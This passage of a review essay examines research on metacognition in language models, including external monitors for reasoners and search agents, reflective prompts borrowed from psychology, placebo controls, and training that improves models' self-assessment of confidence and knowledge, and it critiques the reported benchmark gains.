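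With the 3-billion-parameter supervisor, the larger reasoner's average accuracy on three sets of problems rose from 87.4% to 89.5%, and its output was about a quarter shorter. Soft Thinking, a competing method that needs no second model, reached 89.2% with only slightly more text. The "27.3%" improvement in the paper's abstract matches the relative gain over the weakest competing method on one mathematics contest, from 55% to 70%.

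Dong and colleagues also removed each stage in turn. Without the checks during reasoning, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on one set of problems and 0.7 on another. Without either the planning or the forced stop, accuracy barely changed but the text grew longer. The supervisor's advice therefore accounted for most of the small gain in accuracy, and the budgets accounted for much of the reduction in length.

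The results reveal less about how good the monitoring is. The supervisors' difficulty ratings matched the problem set's official labels only roughly, and those labels don't measure what is hard for this reasoner. The number of times a model writes "wait" is also an ambiguous signal, since it may write the word because it has just caught a mistake.

### A search agent with records of past searches

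*Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the fast and slow monitors for search agents that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey. The fast monitor is based on the idea that an agent's uncertainty is a sign of a problem only when it doesn't match the evidence. An agent should be unsure, for example, when its sources conflict.

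At each step, the monitor groups the five retrieved documents by meaning and calculates the search entropy:

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the evidence in group *i*. If all five documents agree, SE is 0. If three say one thing and two another, and all count equally, it is about 0.67. The monitor also calculates the reasoning entropy, RE, which is the agent's average uncertainty about each next token as it reasons. From past searches that succeeded, Sun and colleagues fitted a line that predicts one from the other:

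expected RE = *a* × SE + *b*

A step that falls more than two standard deviations from the line triggers the slow monitor. This happens when the agent is uncertain although the documents agree, or confident although they conflict. A critic model then reads the step alongside two similar steps from successful searches and two from failed ones. If it finds an error, it adds a suggestion to what the agent reads next.

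The two-stage monitor raised the average accuracy of an agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch on four tests from 57.0% to 63.2%. A critic that examined every step, but had no records of past searches, raised it only to 58.6%. In the timing tests, the critic slowed agents by 12% to 22% and the monitor slowed them by 3% to 7%. This is the fairest of the four comparisons because the monitor did better while adding less time.

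The records explain much of the gain. On one test of 100 questions, the agent scored 51% alone and 62% with the full monitor, but only 53% when Sun and colleagues removed the records. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, had written the notes in those records, so the agent may have benefited as much from that model's advice as from monitoring. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the same notes without a monitor.

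| System and test | Model alone | Best rival shown | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeCo, tool decisions by Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 62.7% (better cut-off) | 74.0% |
| Monitor-Generate-Verify, school mathematics | — | 68.4% (Self-Refine) | 75.4% |
| Meta-R1, 32-billion-parameter reasoner | 87.4% | 89.2% (Soft Thinking) | 89.5% |
| Search monitor, Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% (critic at every step) | 63.2% |

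### What a claim about the whole system has to include

*A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning and Metalearning* (Anderson and Oates, 2007) frames the research question in terms of a component Y that does the thinking, a component X that stands in a metacognitive relation to Y, the system S that benefits, and the environment E. In MeCo, Y is the language model, X is the probe with its thresholds, S is the two together, and E includes the user and the tools.

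Naming all four prevents the common mistake of crediting the model with S's score. Li and colleagues write that MeCo enables language models to assess their own capabilities, but the 74.0% is S's score with the probe. The model itself is unchanged and scores 58.3% without it. Likewise, a better score for Meta-R1 doesn't show whether the large reasoner can catch its own mistakes.

How well X monitors also doesn't determine how much S benefits. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a monitor flags 25 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones. Software then prompts the model to reconsider each flagged answer. If the model corrects 5 of the wrong answers but changes 6 of the right ones to wrong ones, accuracy falls to 69%, even though the monitor was good. Software that looked up every answer in a reliable reference would raise accuracy without a monitor. A researcher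 can isolate the monitor's contribution by comparing its results with those from triggering the same action equally often but at random.

Sun and colleagues tested their critic separately by having it find the step that went wrong in records of failed tasks. When it could consult records of other failures, Qwen3-30B found the exact step in 16% of the hand-built cases and 44% of the automatically generated ones, up from 5% and 19% without them. These scores are low for a component that improved the agent so much, so perhaps a suggestion can help without identifying the original error. In a separate check, between 73% and 80% of suggestions seemed reasonable to both human reviewers.

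A monitor should be compared with a baseline that uses the same resources another way. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, observed that resources a program uses for metareasoning are no longer available for solving the problem, and asked how it should divide them. Oh's system took over a third more time than Self-Refine, and that extra time could have gone into sampling more solutions. Oh's strategies and Sun's records also both came from stronger models, so a fair baseline would need the same information as well as the same time.

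### Who controls how an agent learns

An external loop can also govern how an agent learns. In *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) consider three tasks that any such loop involves: knowing what the agent can do, planning what and how it will learn, and evaluating its progress. They call metacognition extrinsic if mechanisms that humans fixed in advance carry out these tasks, and intrinsic if the agent does.

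For Liu and van der Schaar, whether metacognition is intrinsic depends on "who exercises metacognitive control during learning", so an agent that people programmed can still have intrinsic metacognition.

STaR (2022) is mostly extrinsic by this criterion because the model never assesses its own abilities, chooses its problems or evaluates the training method. The model attempts problems with known answers, and its developers train it further on the reasoning that led to correct answers. When it fails, they give it the answer and it generates reasoning that leads to it.

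Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, is a mixed case. It writes its skills as short programs, keeps them in a library, tracks what it can do and proposes its own next task. It did better than versions that followed a fixed plan, including one designed by experts. But it always learns by exploring and saving programs, and never checks whether another method would work better.

Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed external loops fail when the task or the agent changes. STaR, for example, depends on answers that software can check, so people would have to redesign it for motor skills. A loop that suits a weak agent also may not suit a strong one. They cite work by Song and colleagues on models that train on their own output, in which improvement stalls as the models' ability to solve problems outpaces their ability to judge solutions.

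Results from the systems above partly test the first claim. Li and colleagues fitted thresholds on Metatool and applied them unchanged to two tasks from another test. Before fine-tuning, the resulting decisions were still 3 to 19 points better than the models' own. On four more complex tasks, however, they refitted the thresholds, which is the recurring human intervention that Liu and van der Schaar predict. Sun and colleagues replaced their search records with records from a different test, and the agent's accuracy fell only from 62% to 60%. Fixed monitors can thus still work after a moderate change of task, though none of these results involves a change as large as the one from mathematics to motor skills.

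The second claim is weaker. If an agent cannot tell its good solutions from its bad ones, putting it in charge of its own learning doesn't help, because it will judge its progress just as poorly. A fixed external check, such as a known answer or a test that runs the agent's code, avoids the problem. Oh cites experiments by Stechly and colleagues in which models did worse when they criticised their own solutions and improved only when a reliable outside verifier checked them. The stalled models are therefore at least as much evidence against relying on self-evaluation as against external loops.

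Liu and van der Schaar also conflate being external with being fixed. An external monitor can learn, as in an optional version of Sun and colleagues' monitor that adds new records as the agent works. A mechanism inside a model can also be fixed, if nobody trains the model again. Liu and van der Schaar's argument therefore works against loops that never change, whether they are inside or outside the model. They concede that their case studies are preliminary. They favour dividing the work between people and agents, because an agent with complete control could get stuck in unproductive learning or drift away from human values.

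### Whether an added checker is only supervision

Using a probe or a second model to check a language model is ordinary supervision, like a teacher marking a student's essay. The marking does not give the student metacognition, and calling the check on the model metacognition makes an engineering practice sound like self-knowledge.

Those who use the word this way can reply that Nelson and Narens define the meta level by its function, not its location. Ji and colleagues also allow it to be outside the model.

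The reply is correct about the definition, but if the boundary of the system can go anywhere, any supervision can count as self-monitoring. The student and the teacher together monitor and correct their own work, and so do a factory and its inspector.

Two restrictions keep the claim from becoming empty. The first is to decide before testing what counts as part of the system, based on what people will actually use. MeCo's probe is part of the product if it runs every time the product answers a question, but an auditor who reviews a sample of last month's answers is not.

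The second restriction comes from Nelson and Narens's requirement that the meta level contain a model of the object level. A spelling checker doesn't meet this requirement because, like any checker that inspects only the finished product, it has no information about the writer. Sun and colleagues' fast monitor does have a crude model of the agent, a line that describes how the agent's uncertainty normally changes with the evidence. A monitor of this kind tracks how the work is going.

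With these restrictions, both descriptions of Meta-R1 are accurate. The small model supervises the large one, and the pair monitors itself.

### Where the meta level sits in four hard cases

A probe takes information from inside the model but runs outside it. In MeCo, the model itself doesn't monitor anything, because no part of it receives the probe's score. If engineers built the same calculation into the network, and later layers used the score to decide whether to call a tool, the model would be doing the monitoring. Whether the model monitors itself therefore depends on where the score goes, not on where its inputs come from or which computer calculates it.

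Taking a majority vote over repeated samples belongs to the object level, because it just uses more computation to produce an answer. It resembles self-monitoring because agreement among a model's answers is a good sign of confidence. Suppose software asks a model for the capital of Australia 20 times. The vote returns "Canberra" whether the model gives that answer all 20 times or only 11 times, with "Sydney" the other 9, so the level of agreement doesn't affect what the software does. If the software searched the web whenever agreement fell below 80%, the system would be monitoring its reliability and acting on it, although the model would still have no access to the count.

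The third case is a second copy of the same model that acts as a critic. Identical parameters are weak grounds for calling this self-criticism, because a critic that reads only the finished answer has the same evidence as any other reader. It may also share the first copy's mistakes. If both copies have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the critic will approve that answer. Researchers can test whether using the same model matters by replacing the critic with a different model of similar ability. If the results stay the same, the critic's effect does not depend on the model judging itself. Meta-R1 shows that a much smaller model can also be a useful critic.

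In the last case, a model rereads its written reasoning, writes that a step is wrong and fixes it. This looks most like a person checking their work, because the model does all the monitoring and control itself. But it still gets its information about the reasoning from text that anyone could read.

An ordinary language model does not remember writing a text in any way that gives it an advantage over a fresh copy. The internal results it stores for each token depend only on its parameters and the preceding tokens, so a fresh copy that reads the same complete transcript will compute essentially the same results and be equally able to continue. A critic differs from a model rereading itself mainly because it sees a different prompt or only part of the transcript.

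As with the hospital assistant, a transcript doesn't show which part of the system did the monitoring. In Meta-R1, the supervisor's advice appears in the middle of the large model's reasoning, so a reader could easily credit the large model with noticing an error that the small one found. The system's logs would identify the source of the advice, because they record which tokens the software forced.

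## Prompts and training methods borrowed from psychology

A developer who cannot attach a probe or a second model can still prompt or train the model to check its own work. Many such methods copy their steps from research on how people learn, and the label "metacognitive" reflects that origin. The evidence for them is usually a higher score on some task. A claim that a method works in a model as it does in a student needs separate evidence.

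### From five steps to planning, monitoring and evaluating

*Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhao, 2023) introduced a prompt that leads a model through five stages: interpreting the question, making a preliminary judgment, reconsidering that judgment, deciding, and stating its confidence. Wang and Zhao presented their results as a benefit of mirroring human introspection. Later that year, *Metacognition-Enhanced Few-Shot Prompting with Positive Reinforcement* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2023) drew on students' metacognition for a new way of showing a model worked examples.

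Terms borrowed from psychology can suggest more than a method does. *MDToC* (2025) describes a method for solving mathematics problems with stages of planning, monitoring and reviewing. The reviewing stage discards empty results and picks the most common valid answer (a majority vote), which is quite different from what a student does when she reviews her work.

Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, took their stages from the educational psychologist Ann Brown. Flavell had listed the parts of metacognition, whereas Brown described how a learner regulates her work by planning, monitoring and evaluating it. They compared four prompts, which for school mathematics gave these instructions:

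| Prompt | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard | Give only the final number |
| Step by step | Solve the problem in steps and show the reasoning |
| Five-step | Clarify the quantities, identify the mathematical structure, re-evaluate assumptions, compute the answer, state a confidence level |
| Brown | Analyse the task, plan, monitor, evaluate |

The five-step prompt here is a weak version of Wang and Zhao's method because the model re-evaluates its assumptions before it has computed anything, and so has no draft answer to reconsider. The version for programming problems includes a drafting step before the re-evaluation.

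The Brown prompt is the most detailed. Suppose a bakery makes 48 rolls, sells three-quarters of them in the morning and sells half of the rest in the afternoon, and the question is how many are left. The model works through four phases in a single response:

1. **Task analysis.** It classifies the problem and separates the rules it knows from what it has to work out. It might write that this is arithmetic with fractions and that it needs the number left after the morning.
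2. **Planning.** It outlines its steps and predicts what kind of answer to expect, such as a whole number below 48.
3. **Monitoring.** It carries out the plan, checks any step that seems complex, and says if the plan has to change. Here it finds that 12 rolls are left after the morning and that half of 12 is 6.
4. **Evaluation.** It checks the answer against its prediction. Six is a whole number below 48, so it passes.

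A model that halved the 36 rolls sold in the morning, instead of the 12 remaining, would get 18. That is also a whole number below 48, so it would pass the final check. The model can follow every phase and still miss the error if its prediction is too broad.

### Gains, losses and a preference for visible checking

Elenjical and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an ordinary assistant model, and Qwen3 8B, which writes out its reasoning by default. The table shows the percentage of right answers on three of their six tests. In the review test, the model sees an earlier answer and has to keep or correct it.

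| | Standard | Step by step | Five-step | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama, reviewing an answer | 52.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama, common misconceptions | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen, reviewing an answer | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen, common misconceptions | 49.9 | 50.1 | 53.0 | 50.7 |

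The Brown prompt lowered Llama's score in school mathematics by 11 points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that a small model with no training in long reasoning loses track of the problem while following the format. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the drop.

The paper counts the review test as a success for Llama because the Brown prompt beat the standard one by 15 points. But a plain instruction to reason step by step did better still. The Brown prompt for this test also includes an instruction to keep the earlier answer unless another is clearly better. This instruction could change how readily the model revises an answer without making it better at recognising a wrong one.

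The headline result is a threefold increase in successful self-correction. Volunteers read Qwen's reasoning in 580 pairs of responses without knowing which prompt produced each response. The model corrected 12 of 24 errors with the Brown prompt and 7 of 43 with the other prompts combined. Nearly half of those 43 errors came from the standard prompt, which for school mathematics asks for only a final number and so gives the model no reason to show a correction. With the step-by-step prompt, the model corrected 3 of 12 errors. If the step-by-step and Brown prompts were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between them more than a quarter of the time.

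The volunteers also preferred the Brown responses for self-awareness in 84% of comparisons, excluding ties. Hiding the prompt's name does little to blind this comparison, because a response with a section on monitoring looks self-aware whether or not the monitoring found anything.

Elenjical and colleagues then had each model decide which questions needed the full cycle. The model labelled each question "fast" or "slow" before answering, and only the slow ones got the longer prompt. Llama's score on the review test dropped from 68% to 57%, apparently because it judged difficulty by surface features and labelled short but tricky questions "fast". Describing regulation in the prompt therefore did not give Llama good judgment about when to regulate.

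### A placebo for reflection

Adding reflective instructions to a prompt also makes it longer, divides the response into parts, and makes the model write more before it answers. Extra writing gives the model more computation to draw on, so it can help regardless of its content. Elenjical and colleagues did not test a prompt of equal length without the reflective content, so their results cannot separate the effect of that content from the effects of these other changes.

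Such a control works like a placebo in a drug trial. For the bakery problem, a researcher could keep the four headings but ask the model to restate the question, list the numbers, name the units and repeat the answer in a sentence. The responses would also have to match in length, because even a short prompt can produce a long response. If the placebo helped as much as the Brown prompt, the gain would come from length or structure.

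*SRPO* (2026) reports a control of this kind for a training method that uses written reflections. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy was 65.8% without reflections and 73.3% with reflections on the problem at hand. With reflections of the same length taken from unrelated problems, accuracy was 66.5%, which is within the margin of error of the score without reflections. A generic reflective template added only 2 points. In this experiment, most of the gain depended on comments about the actual problem.

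*Form, Not Content?* (2026) extends the idea to training. It studies small programming models that try to repair their own errors. Its placebo prompt keeps the structure of the real prompt but removes the information about the error or replaces it with information about a different task's error. For the training placebo, a small add-on to the model is trained with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. Without this second placebo, a researcher could mistake the general effects of extra training for the effects of learning from mistakes.

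Reflective wording can also leave both the answer and the confidence unchanged. A model might write that it will check its working, then repeat the same steps and again give 18 rolls with the same confidence. Qwen's score in school mathematics was almost the same with the standard prompt and the Brown prompt, but Elenjical and colleagues did not measure whether its confidence changed. GPT-5-mini's choices also barely changed when Wang and colleagues told it to use its confidence.

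If a prompt outperformed a placebo, that would still not show that the model monitors itself, because an instruction to check the answer may only make it solve the problem twice. Evidence of monitoring would require that the model revise its wrong answers more often than its right ones, and that another model reading the same draft be unable to pick out the errors equally well.

### Asking for confidence can make a model easier to persuade

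If a borrowed prompt worked in models as it does in people, it should have the same side effects. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested one such effect, resistance to persuasion. They cite research in which people resist persuasion better when they reflect on their own attitudes and feel clear and correct about them, and they tested whether a model that has to state its confidence also keeps its answers under persuasion.

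Six models answered yes-or-no questions on general facts, medicine and hate speech. Over up to four turns, each model then read messages arguing for the wrong answer. After every turn, the researchers asked the original question again outside the main conversation, so that a model's polite agreement would not count as a change of mind. In one condition the models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. The score was

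robustness = 100% − share of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong

Asking for confidence lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. In the basic version of the hate-speech test, Qwen 2.5 7B's robustness fell from 61% to 5%. GPT-4o-mini's robustness barely changed in the basic version of the factual test, but it fell from 85% to 36% when a prompt also gave the model a tendency towards confirmation bias.

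Two of the smaller models mostly became more robust. Mistral 7B's score, for example, rose from 5% to 28% on medical questions. These improvements are hard to interpret because the formula counts a model as robust if it is wrong from the start, since it cannot then go from right to wrong. Rating its confidence could therefore raise a model's score by making its initial answers less accurate, but this flaw cannot explain why other scores fell.

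Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may bring out doubts the model would otherwise not express, or that producing a rating may interfere with its answer. A placebo test would help decide between these explanations. Models could give a number from 0 to 5 for something irrelevant, such as how many names the question contains. If this made them as easy to persuade as stating their confidence does, the cause would be the extra task. Under either explanation, the results count against assuming that a prompt will affect a model the way it affects people. In their survey, Liu and colleagues caution that other metacognitive prompts or training might increase resistance to persuasion.

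### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Training can make a change that lasts after the prompt is gone. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The weight that each response gets is its advantage:

advantage = score of the response − average score of the group

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) adjust this weight according to how well the model judges its own performance. They apply the method to faithful calibration, the match between the confidence a model states and its underlying confidence. They estimate underlying confidence by sampling the model repeatedly and measuring how consistent its answers are. A faithfully calibrated model can still be wrong, for example if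 it always gives the same wrong answer and states 100% confidence in it.

The model writes a response in sentences and gives a confidence score for each. The program works out *F*, the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the underlying confidence. The model separately predicts *F*, and the program scores the prediction:

*Z* = 1 − (predicted *F* − actual *F*)²

If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose two responses each exceed the average by 0.10, and 80% of the sentences in both are faithful. The model predicts 70% for one response and 20% for the other. Then *Z* is 0.99 and 0.64, and their advantages from faithfulness are 0.199 and 0.164. Training reinforces both responses, but more strongly the one with the more accurate prediction. Responses less faithful than the average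 are not multiplied this way, so a model gains nothing by writing an unfaithful response and correctly predicting its low faithfulness.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions about general knowledge and tested them on ten sets of questions. A faithfulness score of 1 is perfect:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| With a metacognitive prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
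| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The prompt in the second row tells the model that it is good at judging its own uncertainty. Much of its benefit for Qwen came from one set of questions, on which the score rose from 0.07 to 0.70. The score stayed at 0.53 on the general-knowledge set. The prompt also lowered average accuracy in both models.

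The paper's abstract reports an advantage of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning. This matches the result for Qwen, which performed slightly worse after ordinary reinforcement learning than with no training. For Llama, the advantage was 9%. But after metacognitive feedback, Llama's underlying confidence matched its accuracy less well than after ordinary reinforcement learning, with an error score of 0.26 against 0.20.

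The comparison also doesn't rule out that some of the gain comes from rewarding faithfulness more heavily. A prediction that is off by 30 percentage points still gives a *Z* of 0.91, so even a rather poor self-assessment nearly doubles the weight on a faithful response. A placebo could test this by multiplying the advantages by the same average amount but shuffling the values of *Z* among the responses.

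Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report that the models' predictions of their own faithfulness improved during training. They add that this is not the same as broad metacognitive awareness, which includes many other abilities. They also offer a second stage, in which a separate model turns the first model's confidence numbers into phrases such as "probably" in the text the user reads.

### Selecting models that know what they know

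In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) train a model to say whether it knows the answer to a question, using a method they call Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA). The model answers a trivia question in one conversation. In a separate conversation, it says yes or no to whether it knows the answer, so it cannot judge by rereading what it wrote.

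Because the reward depends on both conversations, Park and colleagues use an evolution strategy, which tests whole models instead of single responses. They make many copies of the model, add a different set of small random changes **ε** to the parameters of each, and give each copy a reward. They then move the original parameters θ towards the changes that did well:

new θ = old θ + α × average of (standardised reward × **ε**)

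Here α sets the size of the step. For each question, a copy earns:

| | Says it knows | Says it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

A model rewarded only for accurate self-reports could earn full reward by answering every question wrongly and saying that it did not know. Under this scheme, that strategy earns 1 point per question, while answering correctly and reporting that it knew the answer earns 2.

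The researchers measured the result with a version of *d′* in which a hit is a "yes" (a claim to know the answer) on a question the model gets right, and a false alarm is a "yes" on one it gets wrong. Qwen2.5 1.5B gives the clearest comparison because its accuracy hardly changed, while its *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.93 after training. The published figures imply that its hit rate stayed at 58% and its false alarm rate fell from 50% to 23%. Four other small models ended with a *d′* between 0.89 and 1.02, close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.94 and 0.95 without this training.

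The improvement carried over to a format not used in training, in which a single prompt contained both the question and the option to say "I don't know". For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the share of questions on which it correctly chose between answering and declining rose from 60% to 78%.

Another test used invented facts so that the model could not rely on how familiar a topic was from its original training. The researchers taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The researchers take this as evidence that the model refers to its internal states, but their other figures make it much weaker evidence. The trained model got 48.9% of the questions wrong, and its yes-or-no reports matched its correctness on 49.0%. Saying "no" every time would have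 matched on 48.9%. The model must have denied knowing almost every answer, including the half it had right, so the *d′* of 0.65 depends on the few times it said "yes".

To find where the training had taken effect, Park and colleagues ranked the changes to the 1.5-billion-parameter model by size and applied only the largest tenth. This produced about three-quarters of the gain in *d′*. They suggest that a specialised network for metacognition might exist. But a tenth of this model is about 150 million parameters, and other kinds of training might show the same pattern. A researcher would have to compare ESMA with training on an unrelated skill before concluding anything about metacognition.

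### One confidence task or two

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested whether different confidence judgments are separate skills in GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, as they largely are in people. In the rating task, a model answers a question and states its confidence. In the comparison task, it sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right.

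To build the training data, the researchers sampled several of a model's own answers to each question and used the most common one as the target answer. For the confidence target, they took the share of samples that agreed with it and looked up how often answers with that much agreement were right. If eight in ten samples agreed, and such answers were right 60% of the time, the target would be about 60%. The model learned to give this figure in a single response.

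Training on ratings worked well on new questions of the same kind. For GPT-4.1-mini in school mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while accuracy stayed about the same. The next table gives AUROCs for the rating task in three subjects that were not in the training data:

| | Before | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
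|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training the model to compare questions did not help it rate its answers, and the reverse did not work reliably either. If training had improved a single sense of certainty used in both tasks, learning one should have helped with the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks at once helped more widely in GPT-4.1-mini. In Llama, it improved ratings but led to worse comparisons in new subjects than training on comparisons alone.

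Liu and colleagues contrast this with the broad gains from metacognitive feedback and suggest that generalisation may be more complicated than either study shows, but the two findings are compatible. The gains from metacognitive feedback carried over from one subject to another, and the gains from training on ratings did too, to a lesser extent. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the gains failed to transfer from one kind of judgment to another, which is a harder test.

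### When a borrowed method becomes the model's own ability

Build C, the hospital assistant with a hidden prompt, drafts a dose, criticises it, rates its confidence and searches if the rating is low. Suppose the engineers train the model on thousands of transcripts of this process and delete the prompt, and the assistant still goes through the same steps. The technique came from psychology, but no prompt or outside component carries it out any more, so it seems to have become a capacity of the model.

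There is a good case for treating self-checking that a model learned in training as the model's own metacognition. A child may learn to check her sums because a teacher makes her do it, and years later she checks them herself. Human confidence is largely learned too, so the fact that the behaviour came from training is no objection. If engineers move the model to another product, the behaviour goes with it.

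But a model's weights hold everything it has learned, including its habits. The assistant may have learned only that answers about rare drugs come with low ratings, and that a rating of 45 comes before a search. It would then reproduce the behaviour in the transcripts without monitoring its own reliability. Training moves the behaviour into the model, but whether it also gives the model self-monitoring depends on what the model learned to respond to.

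Passing a test in an unfamiliar format can show that a model has learned more than a habit tied to particular wording. The ESMA models passed such a test, but the models that Steyvers and colleagues trained on one of two tasks did not carry their skill over to the other. This failure does not prove that a model lacks metacognition, since people's skills do not always carry over between tasks either, but it limits any claim of metacognition to the kind of judgment the model learned.

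A stricter test would use a second model as an outside predictor, as Binder and colleagues did. The second model would be trained on a record of which questions the first one got right. If it could then predict the first model's success on new questions as well as the first model could, the first model's training might have taught it only which questions are hard.

Researchers would also need to show that the report depends on an internal state. Park and colleagues' experiment with partial weight changes does not show this, because it identifies which parameters matter to the trained behaviour but not what information the model uses to decide whether it knows a particular answer.

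The hospital's engineers could run a simpler check by changing what the assistant knows. They could choose two drugs whose doses it always looks up, then teach it the correct dose of one and only the manufacturer and history of the other, without training it further on when to search. Both names would become more familiar. An assistant that monitors its knowledge should stop searching for the first drug's dose but keep searching for the second's. If it stopped searching for both, it would be relying on familiarity. If it kept searching for both, it would be following a learned list of drugs to look up.
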